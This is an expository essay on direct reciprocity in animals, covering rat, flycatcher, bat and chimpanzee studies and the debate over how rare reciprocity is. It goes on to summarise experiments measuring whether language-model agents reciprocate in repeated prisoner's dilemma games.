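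Proposed field experiments could use recorded calls to simulate birds that are present but don't help. A version of this has worked with dwarf mongooses. Researchers played recordings that made particular animals seem to keep watch more often, and the rest of the group groomed those animals more later that day. This shows that mongooses return extra help within hours, but whether starlings adjust their help over seasons remains untested.

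### Norway rats

In laboratory experiments on rats, the experimenters decide which partners help, a step that the starling record lacks. Two rats sit in adjoining compartments, separated by wire mesh. One can pull a stick that moves a tray towards the cage, so that the other gets an oat flake, but the rat that pulls gets nothing.

Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, first tested whether a rat becomes more helpful after receiving help from any other rat. Over five days, each of 19 rats met three strangers that pulled for it or three that did not. On the sixth day, each rat could pull for a new stranger. Rats that had received help pulled 21% more often, at a median of 0.86 pulls a minute compared with 0.71.

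This is generalised reciprocity, in which an animal that has been helped goes on to help anyone. The animal doesn't need to recognise others or remember who did what, which removes two of the five requirements of direct reciprocity. The weakness is that a cheat benefits from the goodwill that other animals have created. The effect was also modest. Rats that had received no help still pulled 0.71 times a minute, so most of their helping was unconditional, at least in the short run. Pulling was still social, because a rat alone in the cage pulled only 0.29 times a minute. In a follow-up, Rutte and Taborsky found that a rat was about 51% more likely to help a partner that had helped it than to help a stranger after receiving help from others.

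Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, made the task harder. Each of 24 test rats met four strangers on four consecutive days, for seven minutes each. In one treatment only the first three partners supplied food, and in the other only the fourth did. On the fifth day one of the four partners returned, and the test rat could feed it. A rat that based its help only on its latest experience would have helped any returning partner less in the first treatment than in the second.

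The rats responded to the particular partner instead. Of the 24, 21 gave more food to the former helper than to the former non-helper. They first pulled after a median of 7 seconds for helpers and 107 for non-helpers, and by the fitted model's estimate, non-helpers got a little over a third as much food. The results did not differ between rats that had met their partner one day earlier and those that had met four days earlier. The rats helped conditionally and could not choose another partner, so their behaviour fits the narrow sense of direct reciprocity.

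Kettler and colleagues chose the rats that had pulled most in training as helpers and those that had pulled least as non-helpers, which weakens the conclusion somewhat. Helpers and non-helpers may have differed in temperament as well as in their record, and a test rat could have reacted to how its partner behaved behind the mesh. Rutte and Taborsky looked for such differences between their own helpers and non-helpers and found none, but they had selected those rats differently.

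The effort of helping matters too. Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012), in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor and benefit*, varied the force needed to move the tray from 1 to 5 newtons, the most a rat could manage. They had taught 14 rats to recognise visual signs for each level, so a rat knew how hard it would have to pull before it touched the stick. Help declined as the required force rose, and Schneeberger and colleagues report a steeper decline for partners that had given nothing. The difference was clearest in the delay before the first pull, which tired muscles can't explain. This delay grew with the required force when the partner was a non-helper, but not when it was a helper.

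In a second experiment, the rats gave more food to hungry partners that weighed less and so were probably in greater need. Both costs and benefits therefore affected how much the rats helped, as the theory requires. But their help changed gradually, with no sharp threshold like w ≥ c/b.

#### Is the task too artificial?

Wild rats don't feed each other by pulling trays, so experimenters train them to do it. Schneeberger and colleagues trained their rats for three months. Kettler and colleagues gave theirs 14 sessions in which two cage-mates took turns feeding each other, with the gap between turns growing to 24 hours. So before any test of reciprocity began, the rats had learned that feeding a partner and getting fed go together. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, call such results interesting but say their importance for rats in nature is unknown. They add that rats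 have commonly ended up not cooperating in experiments designed to match a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Grooming, which rats do without training, is the best evidence that their reciprocity is more than a trained habit of answering one pull with another. According to Schweinfurth and Call, female rats groom partners that have groomed them, and they also trade grooming for food and food for grooming. In another experiment, rats did not repay a partner that had been present when food arrived but had not supplied it, so eating well in a partner's company is not enough to prompt repayment.

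The grooming studies answer the objection about training, but they too took place in captivity. Schweinfurth (2020) explains in *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* that wild rats usually groom each other underground, where nobody sees them, and that comprehensive field data do not exist. Nobody knows even how often members of a large colony meet the same individuals again. The experiments show that rats can reciprocate with several partners over several days, but not how much they do so in the wild.

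### Pied flycatchers

Pied flycatchers, small songbirds, gather to mob owls that come near their nests. Indrikis Krams and colleagues used this behaviour in field experiments, which Carter describes in his thesis. They worked with groups of three breeding pairs (A, B and C) in nestboxes about 50 metres apart. When they placed a model owl at A's nest, C came to help, but B could not because the experimenters were holding it captive. They then presented owls at B's and C's nests at the same time. Pair A went to help C in 30 of 32 trials.

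The result so far could be explained by partner choice, since pair A had two neighbours to choose between. In a follow-up, the owl appeared only at B's nest. In eight of nine trials, C joined the mobbing and A did not. Pair A withheld help from the neighbour that had not helped it, even though no other neighbour needed help.

In two later experiments, birds whose nestboxes stood only 20 to 24 metres apart always helped their neighbours, whatever those neighbours had done. At 69 to 84 metres, their help again depended on the neighbours' past help. An owl 20 metres away also threatens the helper's own nest, so the helper benefits from driving it off regardless of what its neighbours did before. In the terms of the purchasing agents, the private gain g exceeds the cost at short distances, and mutualism replaces reciprocity as the basis for helping.

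The other experiment varied the apparent reason for a neighbour's failure to help. The researchers removed pair B in both conditions, but in one they played B's alarm calls, so that B seemed to be at home and unwilling to join in. Pair A later helped B in only 2 of 20 cases, compared with 20 of 21 when B had been silent and plainly absent. The distinction between unwilling and unable neighbours may also be relevant to the vampire bats, whose donors had been hungry or missing when they gave nothing.

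Critics have proposed simpler explanations. Richard Connor suggested that A avoided B's nest because of a possible parasite infestation, and other biologists doubted that a bird gives up enough by joining a mob to need repayment. Leimar and McNamara point out that the birds that start mobbing are often parents with a nest nearby, while those that join later run less risk and gain more from a large mob. The joiners also often belong to other species, which makes a system of repayment less likely. These points explain well why a flycatcher would join a mob at all, but not as well why its decision depended on whether an absent neighbour had seemed to be at home.

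### Chimpanzees

Observers can measure repayment in seconds when chimpanzees groom each other. In *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay*, Phelps, Ng and colleagues (2018) analysed 832 pairs of grooming events among 26 chimpanzees at Chester Zoo. They separated repayment that began while the first animal was still grooming from repayment that came after a break. The study observed captive animals and included no experiment.

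Within an unbroken bout, each extra minute of grooming by one chimpanzee was associated with about 40 more seconds of grooming by the other. After a break, it was associated with about three more seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chimpanzees may barely need to keep track of grooming to match each other within a bout, since two animals that groom each other at the same time and stop together will have groomed for similar amounts of time.

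Phelps and colleagues also point out that grooming can look reciprocal by chance. If two chimpanzees groom each other for random lengths of time with the same average, their totals will get closer to balance as the bouts add up, even though neither is repaying the other. An earlier study of wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire had found that grooming became more evenly balanced over longer periods. To see how much of such a pattern chance could explain, Phelps and colleagues replaced the recorded times with random draws from each animal's own record. Delayed grooming at Chester looked no more balanced than the random version, whether they added it up over 20 minutes or four hours.

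Their result counts against chimpanzees matching favours precisely over a few hours, but leaves looser forms of reciprocity possible. The longest gap they could measure was under four and a half hours, so they would have missed repayment the next day. A chimpanzee might also return a favour without matching its length, because it can't remember exactly how long it lasted or because the length doesn't matter to it.

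### The cases side by side

| Animal | Type of evidence | Did researchers stop the return of help? | What the helpers did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vampire bats | Field observation and captive experiments | Yes, in captivity | Bonds appeared unaffected |
| Superb starlings | Field observation | No | Unknown |
| Norway rats | Laboratory experiments | Yes | Gave less, and more slowly |
| Pied flycatchers | Field experiments | Yes | Mostly withheld help, unless the owl was close or the neighbour was plainly absent |
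| Chimpanzees | Zoo observation | No | Unknown |

Rats and flycatchers give the clearest evidence that animals withhold help from partners that did not help them. In both cases, the experimenters arranged a conspicuous failure to help and tested the response soon afterwards. The bats and starlings have relationships that last for years, and their help balances over months or seasons, if at all. A single lapse matters little over that time, so a short experiment may not provoke a response.

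None of this requires animals to keep exact accounts of help given and received. Rats returned roughly what they had received, flycatchers made allowance for absence, and chimpanzees did not match times across a break. Kinship or a direct stake in the outcome also supports much of the helping outside the laboratory. Bats and starlings favour relatives, and flycatchers defend their own nests. The rat experiments come closest to isolating reciprocity because they paired unrelated animals that seem to form no lasting bonds, but their relevance to life in the wild is the least certain.

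## Why biologists disagree about how rare reciprocity is

Biologists draw opposite conclusions from evidence of this kind. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* cites reciprocal exchanges of various kinds in over 160 species. But Hammerstein (2003), in *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?*, concluded that three decades of research had found only a modest number of examples in animals, and Mathew (2024) titled a *Nature* article *Why reciprocity is common in humans but rare in other animals*.

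Carter argues that reciprocity seems rare mainly because the meaning of the word has changed. Biologists came to equate it with tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Carter finds four faults in how they then defined and tested it:

- They assumed that reciprocity requires sophisticated cognition.
- They looked only for quick responses to a single partner.
- They asked for proof that helping has a fitness cost in the short term, even though successful reciprocity repays that cost.
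- They treated the partner's return as a fixed response, so almost any case could pass for pseudoreciprocity.

Some of these charges hold up better than others.

### Partners that can leave

Hammerstein's main objection to the repeated game as a model of animal life is that its two players have to stay together, as if by "magic glue", while most animals can leave. Repeated meetings alone therefore don't show that two animals are in a repeated game. A driver who fills up at the same petrol station every week can still switch when another is cheaper.

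Hammerstein's main example is the black hamlet, a reef fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Eggs are scarce and sperm is plentiful, so a hamlet would gain by fertilising the eggs of several partners. Instead, two hamlets divide their eggs into parcels and take turns offering them. Eric Fischer, who described this trade, interpreted it as tit-for-tat. Hammerstein replies that if two hamlets had to stay together, neither would have a reason to cheat, because each needs the other to fertilise its eggs before nightfall. The temptation is to fertilise a parcel and then leave for another partner, but a hamlet that does so spends part of a short afternoon searching and abandons a partner that still has eggs to offer.

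Suppose one side gives its help in n equal parcels and loses c in total by helping. A cheat that takes a parcel and leaves without returning one saves c/n, but loses s in searching for the next partner. It gains nothing by cheating if s is at least c/n. Smaller parcels can make up for easier searching, but if s is zero, no parcel is small enough to make cheating unprofitable.

Impala are a similar case. They take turns removing ticks from each other's heads and necks. A herd offers many other partners, but an impala that starts a new exchange has to groom first, and this seems to discourage switching enough to keep the current exchange going.

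Hammerstein's argument shows that biologists had applied the repeated game too widely, but some animals come close to its conditions. He himself names territorial neighbours, because they lose a lot by moving to another territory. Carter describes experiments on hooded warblers and song sparrows in which researchers played a male's song inside his neighbour's territory, as if he had intruded. The neighbour then became more aggressive towards that male in particular. Whether leaving a neighbour in peace counts as "help" is a matter of definition, but the birds' restraint clearly depended on what the neighbour did.

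### Patience, counting and memory

Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, argued that reciprocity is rare because animals' cognitive abilities are limited. An animal that helps now and gets its return later has to wait for it, judge whether it was enough, and remember who owes what.

Estimates of patience differ widely between species. They use a formula in which a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD) now, so it loses half its value after a delay of 1/k. The estimates of k are 0.67 per second for pigeons, 0.17 per second for rats and 0.014 per month for humans choosing between sums of money. A reward therefore loses half its value after 1.5 seconds for a pigeon, six seconds for a rat and about six years for a person. In the standard example, where a helper gives up 1 and later receives 2, a rat that helped only to get help in return would need to receive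 it within six seconds.

Experiments with blue jays support the point about patience. When the birds played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food, they cooperated consistently only if their opponent played tit-for-tat and the food accumulated in view over several rounds before they could eat it. This delay meant that defecting no longer brought a quicker meal.

Animals can count small favours more easily than large ones. A rat that must press a key four times for food usually gets it right, but when the target is 24 it often presses between 20 and 30 times. Remembering favours gets harder as the number of partners grows and the gaps between favours lengthen.

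Carter answers that animals may have specialised abilities for exchanging favours, just as food-storing birds can remember thousands of hiding places for months. The comparison shows that evolution can overcome cognitive limits, but not that it has done so for favours. His plant examples are stronger evidence that reciprocity does not always require cognition, because plants cut off resources to root bacteria that supply too little in return. However, a plant deals with many bacteria at once and can favour the better ones, so this is partly partner choice.

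Two other experiments suggest that the limits are looser than Stevens and Hauser's conclusion implies. They describe one, by Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind, in which some people played a memory game between rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Those people used a generous version of tit-for-tat, while the others used strategies closer to win-stay, lose-shift, which demand more memory. The two groups' overall outcomes did not differ. In *High mutual cooperation rates in rats learning reciprocal altruism*, Delmas, Lew and Zanutto (2019) trained rats against a tit-for-tat opponent, using food as the reward and time-outs as the penalty. Mutual cooperation was by far the most likely state, at 85%. Because the rats were trained against a scripted opponent, the result shows that they can learn to cooperate this way but not whether they do so in a colony.

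Stevens later took a more differentiated view, writing with Duque in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism* (2016) that different forms of reciprocity need different psychological building blocks. This helps explain why rats, for which a reward loses half its value with six seconds of delay, still favoured partners that had fed them four days earlier.

### Repaying help and helping in order to be repaid

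An animal can repay a favour without thinking about the future. Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026), in *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, distinguish retrospective reciprocity, which repays past help, from prospective reciprocity, which is help given in the expectation of a return. They describe retrospective reciprocity as widespread across species, but researchers have so far documented prospective reciprocity only in humans.

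A rat may feed a former helper because the earlier help left it well disposed towards that partner. If animals with this tendency leave more offspring, natural selection will favour it, even though no rat compares the effort of helping now with the food it might receive later. Steep discounting is therefore a serious obstacle to prospective reciprocity but a much smaller one to returning past help. Conditional help is beneficial when w ≥ c/b, whether or not the animal knows anything about w.

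Children also develop the two abilities at different ages. According to Keupp and colleagues, they begin to repay help at around two or three, but they don't help with a return in mind until about five.

Researchers have looked for prospective reciprocity in other primates. In *Reciprocity in group-living animals*, Schino and Aureli describe a study of mandrills in which the dominant male was more likely to support a female in a fight just after she had groomed him. Females could have groomed him before attacking, but they didn't. One pair of orang-utans did take turns giving each other tokens that only the recipient could use, but a later study with more apes found no systematic exchange. A few negative results can't settle whether prospective reciprocity exists in other species, and Keupp and colleagues still call it an open question.

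Repayment alone can't start cooperation, because two animals that only repay help will wait for each other forever. Tit-for-tat avoids this by cooperating in the first round. Animals can start cooperating without foresight if they give some help unconditionally, as the rats did when they pulled for strangers, or if they begin with help that takes little effort, as the vampire bats did with grooming.

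### Does the helper lose anything, and does the partner have a choice?

In a 2009 review, Tim Clutton-Brock interpreted most cooperation between unrelated animals as mutualism or manipulation. Carter quotes one of his examples, in which an animal repeatedly grooms a dominant animal to get it used to the groomer's presence, and so gains shelter from competitors. On this interpretation, the groomer takes advantage of the dominant animal's usual behavior rather than being repaid for the grooming.

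Clutton-Brock also objected that nobody had shown a net fitness cost at the time of helping in any claimed case of reciprocity. Carter calls this demand a paradox, because reciprocity works by ensuring that the helper does not lose out. Carter is only partly right, because the cost c is what an animal loses by helping instead of refusing *if its partner's later behaviour stays the same*. An experimenter could in principle measure that by preventing any return. But measuring it in lifetime offspring is nearly impossible, and critics have rejected substitutes such as energy spent or the risk of meeting a predator. We therefore can't infer much about how common reciprocity is from the missing proof.

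Carter's complaint about by-products also has some merit. The hamlets' egg trade can be classed as reciprocity if each parcel counts as a separate interaction, or as something simpler if the whole afternoon counts as one. In another of his examples, lions can lead the charge against intruders or hang back. A male may lose all his cubs if the intruders win, so he can benefit from charging even if he does so alone. A lioness may lose only some of hers, so hanging back can be better for her if the others do the same. A biologist applying the definitions strictly would then have to call the same charge pseudoreciprocity in males and reciprocity in females.

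Still, experiments can sometimes separate the two by a difference in behaviour that exists whichever terms biologists use. The pied flycatchers became selective only when the owl was too far away to threaten their own nests.

Other explanations for why reciprocity is rare concern the difficulty of agreeing on what a partner has done or intends to do. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Clutton-Brock argued that reciprocity requires detailed arrangements for future exchanges, and therefore language. *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) says the problem is detecting cooperative intent, since a partner may have reason to hide its plans. Arizona State University's *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* reports Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd's proposal that humans reciprocate more than other animals because third parties settle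 disputes.

All three plausibly explain why people can exchange favours that take months to arrange, but they don't rule out simpler repayment. Rats repay help without language or a judge, and the flycatchers distinguished a neighbour that seemed unwilling to help from one that was plainly absent.

### What short studies miss

The usual test of reciprocity is whether an animal changes its behaviour towards a partner that has just helped it or failed to help it. Schino and Aureli point out that this test detects only what they call partner control, in which an animal rewards or punishes a fixed partner. The test can miss partner choice, because an animal may compare how much help it has received from everyone in its group over months and then favour the most generous.

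Most of Schino and Aureli's evidence comes from primates. Three meta-analyses covering dozens of species found that animals gave more help to those that had helped them more. In studies that timed the return of grooming, animals repaid only 7–35% of grooming episodes immediately. When researchers removed these episodes from the analysis, the long-term correlation between giving and receiving remained. Japanese macaques showed a strong long-term relation but no short-term one. Schino and Aureli conclude that partner choice is the main process wherever researchers have studied both short-term and long-term relations.

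Old relationships can also hide short-term responses. Carter mentions an experiment in which one chimpanzee always pulled for the same partner, whatever that partner had done. People similarly keep closer track of favours from strangers than from friends.

But Schino and Aureli also describe simulations in which the correlation appears only because some animals spend more time near each other. They add that helping whoever is nearby loses to selfish strategies, while helping the most generous partners can beat them. This makes partner choice more plausible as an evolved strategy, but the animals in any one study could still be helping their neighbours for other reasons.

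Stevens and Hauser considered whether researchers had used the wrong species or methods, but rejected that explanation because biologists had already studied cooperation in many species and in several ways. Even so, all of those studies could miss reciprocity if each was too short. If an animal responds to only one lapse in ten, as the vampire bats might, an experimenter would have to stage 29 lapses to have a 95% chance of seeing even one response. The starlings' reciprocity also became visible only in a long record. Short studies could therefore explain why good evidence of reciprocity is missing, but their shortness is not evidence that reciprocity occurs.

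### Which parts of the dispute are about words

Hammerstein calls reciprocity rare. Schino and Aureli call it common in group-living animals, but they count partner choice as reciprocity. Both sides find that animals seldom reward and punish a fixed partner except in quick exchanges, and both give partner choice a larger role. If reciprocity means only direct reciprocity, most of Schino and Aureli's evidence supports Hammerstein.

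Trivers' original theory doesn't settle which sense of "reciprocity" is correct. Carter emphasises that Trivers used the term broadly. Leimar and McNamara agree, but they stress that neither of his main animal examples, cleaner fish and warning calls, was strict reciprocity. On their reading, he never claimed that strict reciprocity was important in other animals.

Schweinfurth and Call also use a broad definition, but they add the factual claim that animals reciprocate through several mechanisms, some of which need little memory. A rat can go by its last encounter with a partner, and a bat by a bond built up over years. Carter likewise lists Taborsky, who co-authored the rat experiments, among those who think biologists have underrated reciprocity. The rat experiments are evidence against the claim that other animals can't reciprocate, whatever the behaviour is called.

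Some factual questions remain open however reciprocity is defined. Nobody knows how often wild animals deal with partners they can't easily replace, or whether long-term partners withdraw help after months without a return. Often it is also unclear whether the partner would do better by taking the help and giving nothing. Leimar and McNamara see a growing tendency to consider alternatives to strict reciprocity, but also regard the issue as unsettled.

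### Which explanations carry over to software agents

Each explanation for the rarity of reciprocity in animals involves a condition that makes reciprocity difficult or unnecessary, and one can ask whether AI agents face the same condition. The rarity alone is not evidence that reciprocity will be rare in software, because animals evolved, whereas developers train AI models, largely on text that people wrote, and operators then configure them.

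Agents may not learn the behaviour with the highest payoff, because how they learn can affect what they do as much as the payoffs can. Hammerstein describes an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in which people played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length, each with a new partner. The players learned to defect near the end, but defection never spread back to anywhere near the first round, even though backward induction predicts defection from the start.

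| Explanation of rarity | Does it carry over to software? | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited memory and patience | Only weakly | Whether operators keep records and value later returns |
| Too few repeated meetings | It may | The number of exchanges per partner |
| Easy changes of partner | It may | The cost of finding the next partner |
| Simpler mechanisms suffice | It may | Whether the principals have other ways to secure help |
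| Poor detection by researchers | Hardly at all in experiments | Access to records of deployed agents |

Limited memory is a weak explanation for why reciprocity would be rare among software agents, because records take little storage. Tit-for-tat needs one bit per partner, so the last moves of a million partners fit in 125 kilobytes, not counting their names. Operators can add memory where an agent lacks it. An agent's patience depends on its principal's goals. A company that discounts future income at 10% a year loses only about 0.2% of a favour's value by waiting a week. A badly designed agent could still put immediate gains first, but this isn't inevitable in software.

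The number of meetings is a more serious limit. In the standard example, reciprocity requires an agent to expect at least one more exchange with the same partner. Suppose an agent always expects to make another 500 exchanges, spread evenly over 1,000 partners. It expects an average of only half an exchange with each partner, so it does better by shirking. If it expects 2,000 exchanges instead, the average rises to two and cooperation becomes the better choice. Speed and good records can therefore support reciprocity even in a large market, as long as the number of partners doesn't grow as fast as the number of exchanges.

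Changing partners may be even easier for software than for a hamlet fish, because finding a new partner can take almost no effort. Splitting the work into smaller parcels limits how much a cheat can take each time. The purchasing agents could, for example, exchange their reports one page at a time. But every page needs checking, and the effort of checking may soon outweigh the benefit of the protection.

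Reciprocity may be rare because simpler mechanisms often make it unnecessary. Agents may cooperate without it because they have a common owner or because each gains from its own careful work. Agents with different principals can often pay for work on the spot, so neither has to rely on a later favour. Animals have few ways to exchange benefits immediately, apart from activities such as grooming, in which both sides want the same thing at the same time. This explanation may therefore apply more strongly to software than to animals.

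Poor detection would only make reciprocity look rare. Detection should be much less of a problem in experiments on software, because the experimenter sets c and b and can record every move. The experimenter can also restart the same agent from the same point, once with a partner that cooperates and once with one that defects, which biologists can't do with a bat. Deployed agents are harder to study, because companies own the records and may have no reason to share them.

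## Whether AI agents reciprocate in repeated games

The rat and flycatcher experiments gave an animal a partner that had helped or had failed to help, then recorded what the animal did. Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model by describing a game in the prompt, asking for a move, and reporting the result before the next round. Early results varied by model. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in 100-round games and rarely retaliated against partners that defected occasionally. GPT-4 defected in every round after its partner defected once. Results for newer models also vary widely, partly because researchers measure the response in different ways.

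### Measuring the response to a partner

The obvious measure of reciprocity is how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated, minus how often it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat scores 1. An agent that ignores its partner should score 0, but in a repeated game it may not, because the partner's last move is often a reply to the agent's earlier moves.

An agent that ignores its partner can still appear to reciprocate strongly. If the agent repeats its own last move 90% of the time and its partner plays tit-for-tat, the partner's last move is a copy of the agent's move two rounds ago. The agent therefore cooperates with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if the partner has just cooperated, and 0.18 if the partner has just defected. The measure of reciprocity is the difference between these probabilities, 0.64.

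The remedy is to hold the agent's own last move fixed. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separate the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Let p_CD be the probability that the agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and likewise for p_CC, p_DC and p_DD, with the agent's own move always first. Then:

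- Reciprocity is the average effect of the partner's move, ½[(p_CC − p_CD) + (p_DC − p_DD)].
- Persistence is the average effect of the agent's own move, ½[(p_CC − p_DC) + (p_CD − p_DD)].

The agent in the example correctly scores 0 on reciprocity and 0.8 on persistence. Han and colleagues also warn against using p_CD − p_DC to measure reciprocity, as other researchers often have. It equals persistence minus reciprocity, so a perfect tit-for-tat player scores −1.

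Even the corrected measure can miss a response to the partner's behavior. Win-stay, lose-shift has a reciprocity of 0, although its next move always depends on what the partner just did. If the partner cooperated, it cooperates after its own cooperation but defects after its own defection. If the partner defected, it does the reverse, so the two effects cancel. The animal studies tested only whether a helper stops helping a partner that stops returning help, which corresponds to the difference p_CC − p_CD.

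### Most of the larger models withdraw help

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the problem by asking about each outcome of the previous round separately. They described the game in neutral terms, calling the two moves L and R, and used Axelrod and Hamilton's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told the model what had happened in the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. The table shows how often each model cooperated and the two measures calculated from those rates.

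| Model | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected | Reciprocity | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | about 100% | 0.27 | −0.27 |
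| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | 0.58 | −0.14 |

All five models passed the animal test. Four always stopped cooperating after a partner exploited them, and Llama did so about 75% of the time. The models differed mainly in what they did after defecting themselves.

Claude's pattern, which game theorists call Forgiver, retaliates once and then offers cooperation again. This is very slightly too forgiving. A permanent defector facing Forgiver alternately scores 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Since the 5 comes first, the defector ends up ahead if there is any chance the game will end. None of the other four models exploited this. Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues ran among the strategies they had inferred.

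A model that sees one past round and gives one answer isn't really playing a repeated game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play whole games, usually of ten rounds, with the full history in the prompt. Some of the results from the games that involved cooperation:

| Model | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected |
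| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

These figures use the simple measure, which doesn't correct for the model's own last move, so a model's tendency to repeat itself may inflate the gaps. That tendency can't fully explain the gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which opened with cooperation in at least 99% of games. If it had only repeated itself, it would have kept cooperating with defectors. The most capable models also played each scripted opponent only once per game.

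GPT-5 Nano's gap is tiny because the model almost never cooperates and so has almost no help to withdraw, whereas an agent that helps everyone has a gap of zero because it never withdraws help. Not all of the developer's models cooperate so rarely. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time overall.

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest reciprocity of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested, but Affonso found that it cooperated more after a defection. The two studies used different prompts, and Affonso pooled several games. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. A principal can't learn much from a model's reciprocity score without knowing the prompt and the game that produced it.

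The closest equivalent to the decisive animal experiment is to have a partner change its behaviour mid-game. Singh (2025) tried this in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, after testing language models against 240 classical strategies. The models responded to a scripted change in their partner's behaviour within a few rounds, at least as fast as people do.

### Small models, and reasoning about one round at a time

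Results for small models are much less consistent. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Every model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four scripted partners. Some partners used versions of the extortionate strategies that Press and Dyson discovered, and others used generous counterparts.

Three of the five were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On average they cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, but the difference varied widely, from 53 points for Qwen3-8B to 33 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model and 2 for Olmo 3. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had ordinary instruction training and together cooperated 3 points less with generous partners than with extortionate ones. Llama cooperated 28 points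 more often after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. It had cooperated in the previous round in both cases, so a tendency to repeat its own last move can't explain the difference.

Qwen's written reasoning shows one way a model can fail to reciprocate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner that cooperates with probability p, it calculated that cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1. Defecting earns more for every p, so it defected. The algebra is right for a single round, but it treats p as fixed, whereas a reciprocating partner's p changes in response to the model's moves. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for one round may not bring the highest total. The difference in Qwen's behavior towards the two kinds of partner rose from 53 points to 80. Qwen could evidently reciprocate, but had been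 treating each round as a separate game. The same sentence did not help the instruction-trained model they tried it on.

A bigger difference doesn't necessarily mean better play, though. Full cooperation is the best reply even to an extortionate strategy, so a model that maximized only its own points would treat both kinds of partner alike and score 0 on this measure.

### When the partner's move counts for less

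Han and colleagues applied the corrected measure to actual play between copies of the same model. They ran 10,000 ten-round games with five commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20. They varied the prompts across five languages and ten payoff scales, and in each prompt they described the agent to itself as either cooperative or selfish.

Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, by a modest margin for Claude and a much wider one for the others. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen, which cooperated less after its partner had cooperated.

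Part of this persistence may come from the design. If the line about being cooperative made some agents always cooperate, and the line about being selfish made others always defect, an agent's last move would perfectly predict its next one in the pooled data, even though no agent was responding to its own past moves. Unconditional play was common, especially in Qwen and Grok. The prompt also announced that the tenth round was the last, which gives agents less reason to reciprocate. The study therefore shows that the partner's last move was a weaker predictor than the agent's own, but not that the models repeat a move because they made it before.

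The main experiment gives a stronger reason for doubt. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes neither c/b nor w, so it shouldn't affect whether reciprocity is worthwhile. Yet Grok's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91% across the ten payoff scales, and Claude's between 37% and 45%. Qwen and Grok also cooperated more under the selfish instruction than under the cooperative one, at every scale. Something other than a comparison of wb with c therefore drove much of this behaviour.

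Agents can reach a compromise without responding to each other's concessions. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave 800 agents a task that 764 people had already done. Two players each choose one of nine locations. Locations further out offer larger rewards but carry a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair ends up at the midpoint of their choices and shares the outcome. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

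Cautious and bold agents moved towards each other, as people do. Okada and colleagues then tested whether a player conceded after its partner had just conceded, which would appear as a negative coefficient. The coefficient was −0.147 for people and −0.016 for the agents, and the agents' figure could not be distinguished from zero. The agents also adjusted much less than people did to the distance remaining between them and their partner.

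This test measures mutual adjustment more than cooperation in the sense of b and c, since the two players share every gain and loss. It also used a single model, and an agent instructed to love risk may be slower to adjust than a person who naturally does. Still, as with the starlings and the chimpanzees, two parties can end up even without either responding to the other.

### Longer memories and grudges

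Direct reciprocity requires memory, but tit-for-tat requires remembering only the other player's last move. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when they can see much more of the history. They had seven open models play four games against copies of themselves. After each round the game continued with probability 0.99, up to 500 rounds, and the prompt included this rule. They varied the number of past rounds the agents could see from 0 to 80.

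When seven models played the prisoner's dilemma without seeing any history, their cooperation rates ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 12B to 82% for Mistral 7B. When they saw only the last round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time. This fits the theory of reciprocity, because an agent that can't see what its partner did can't make its help conditional on that.

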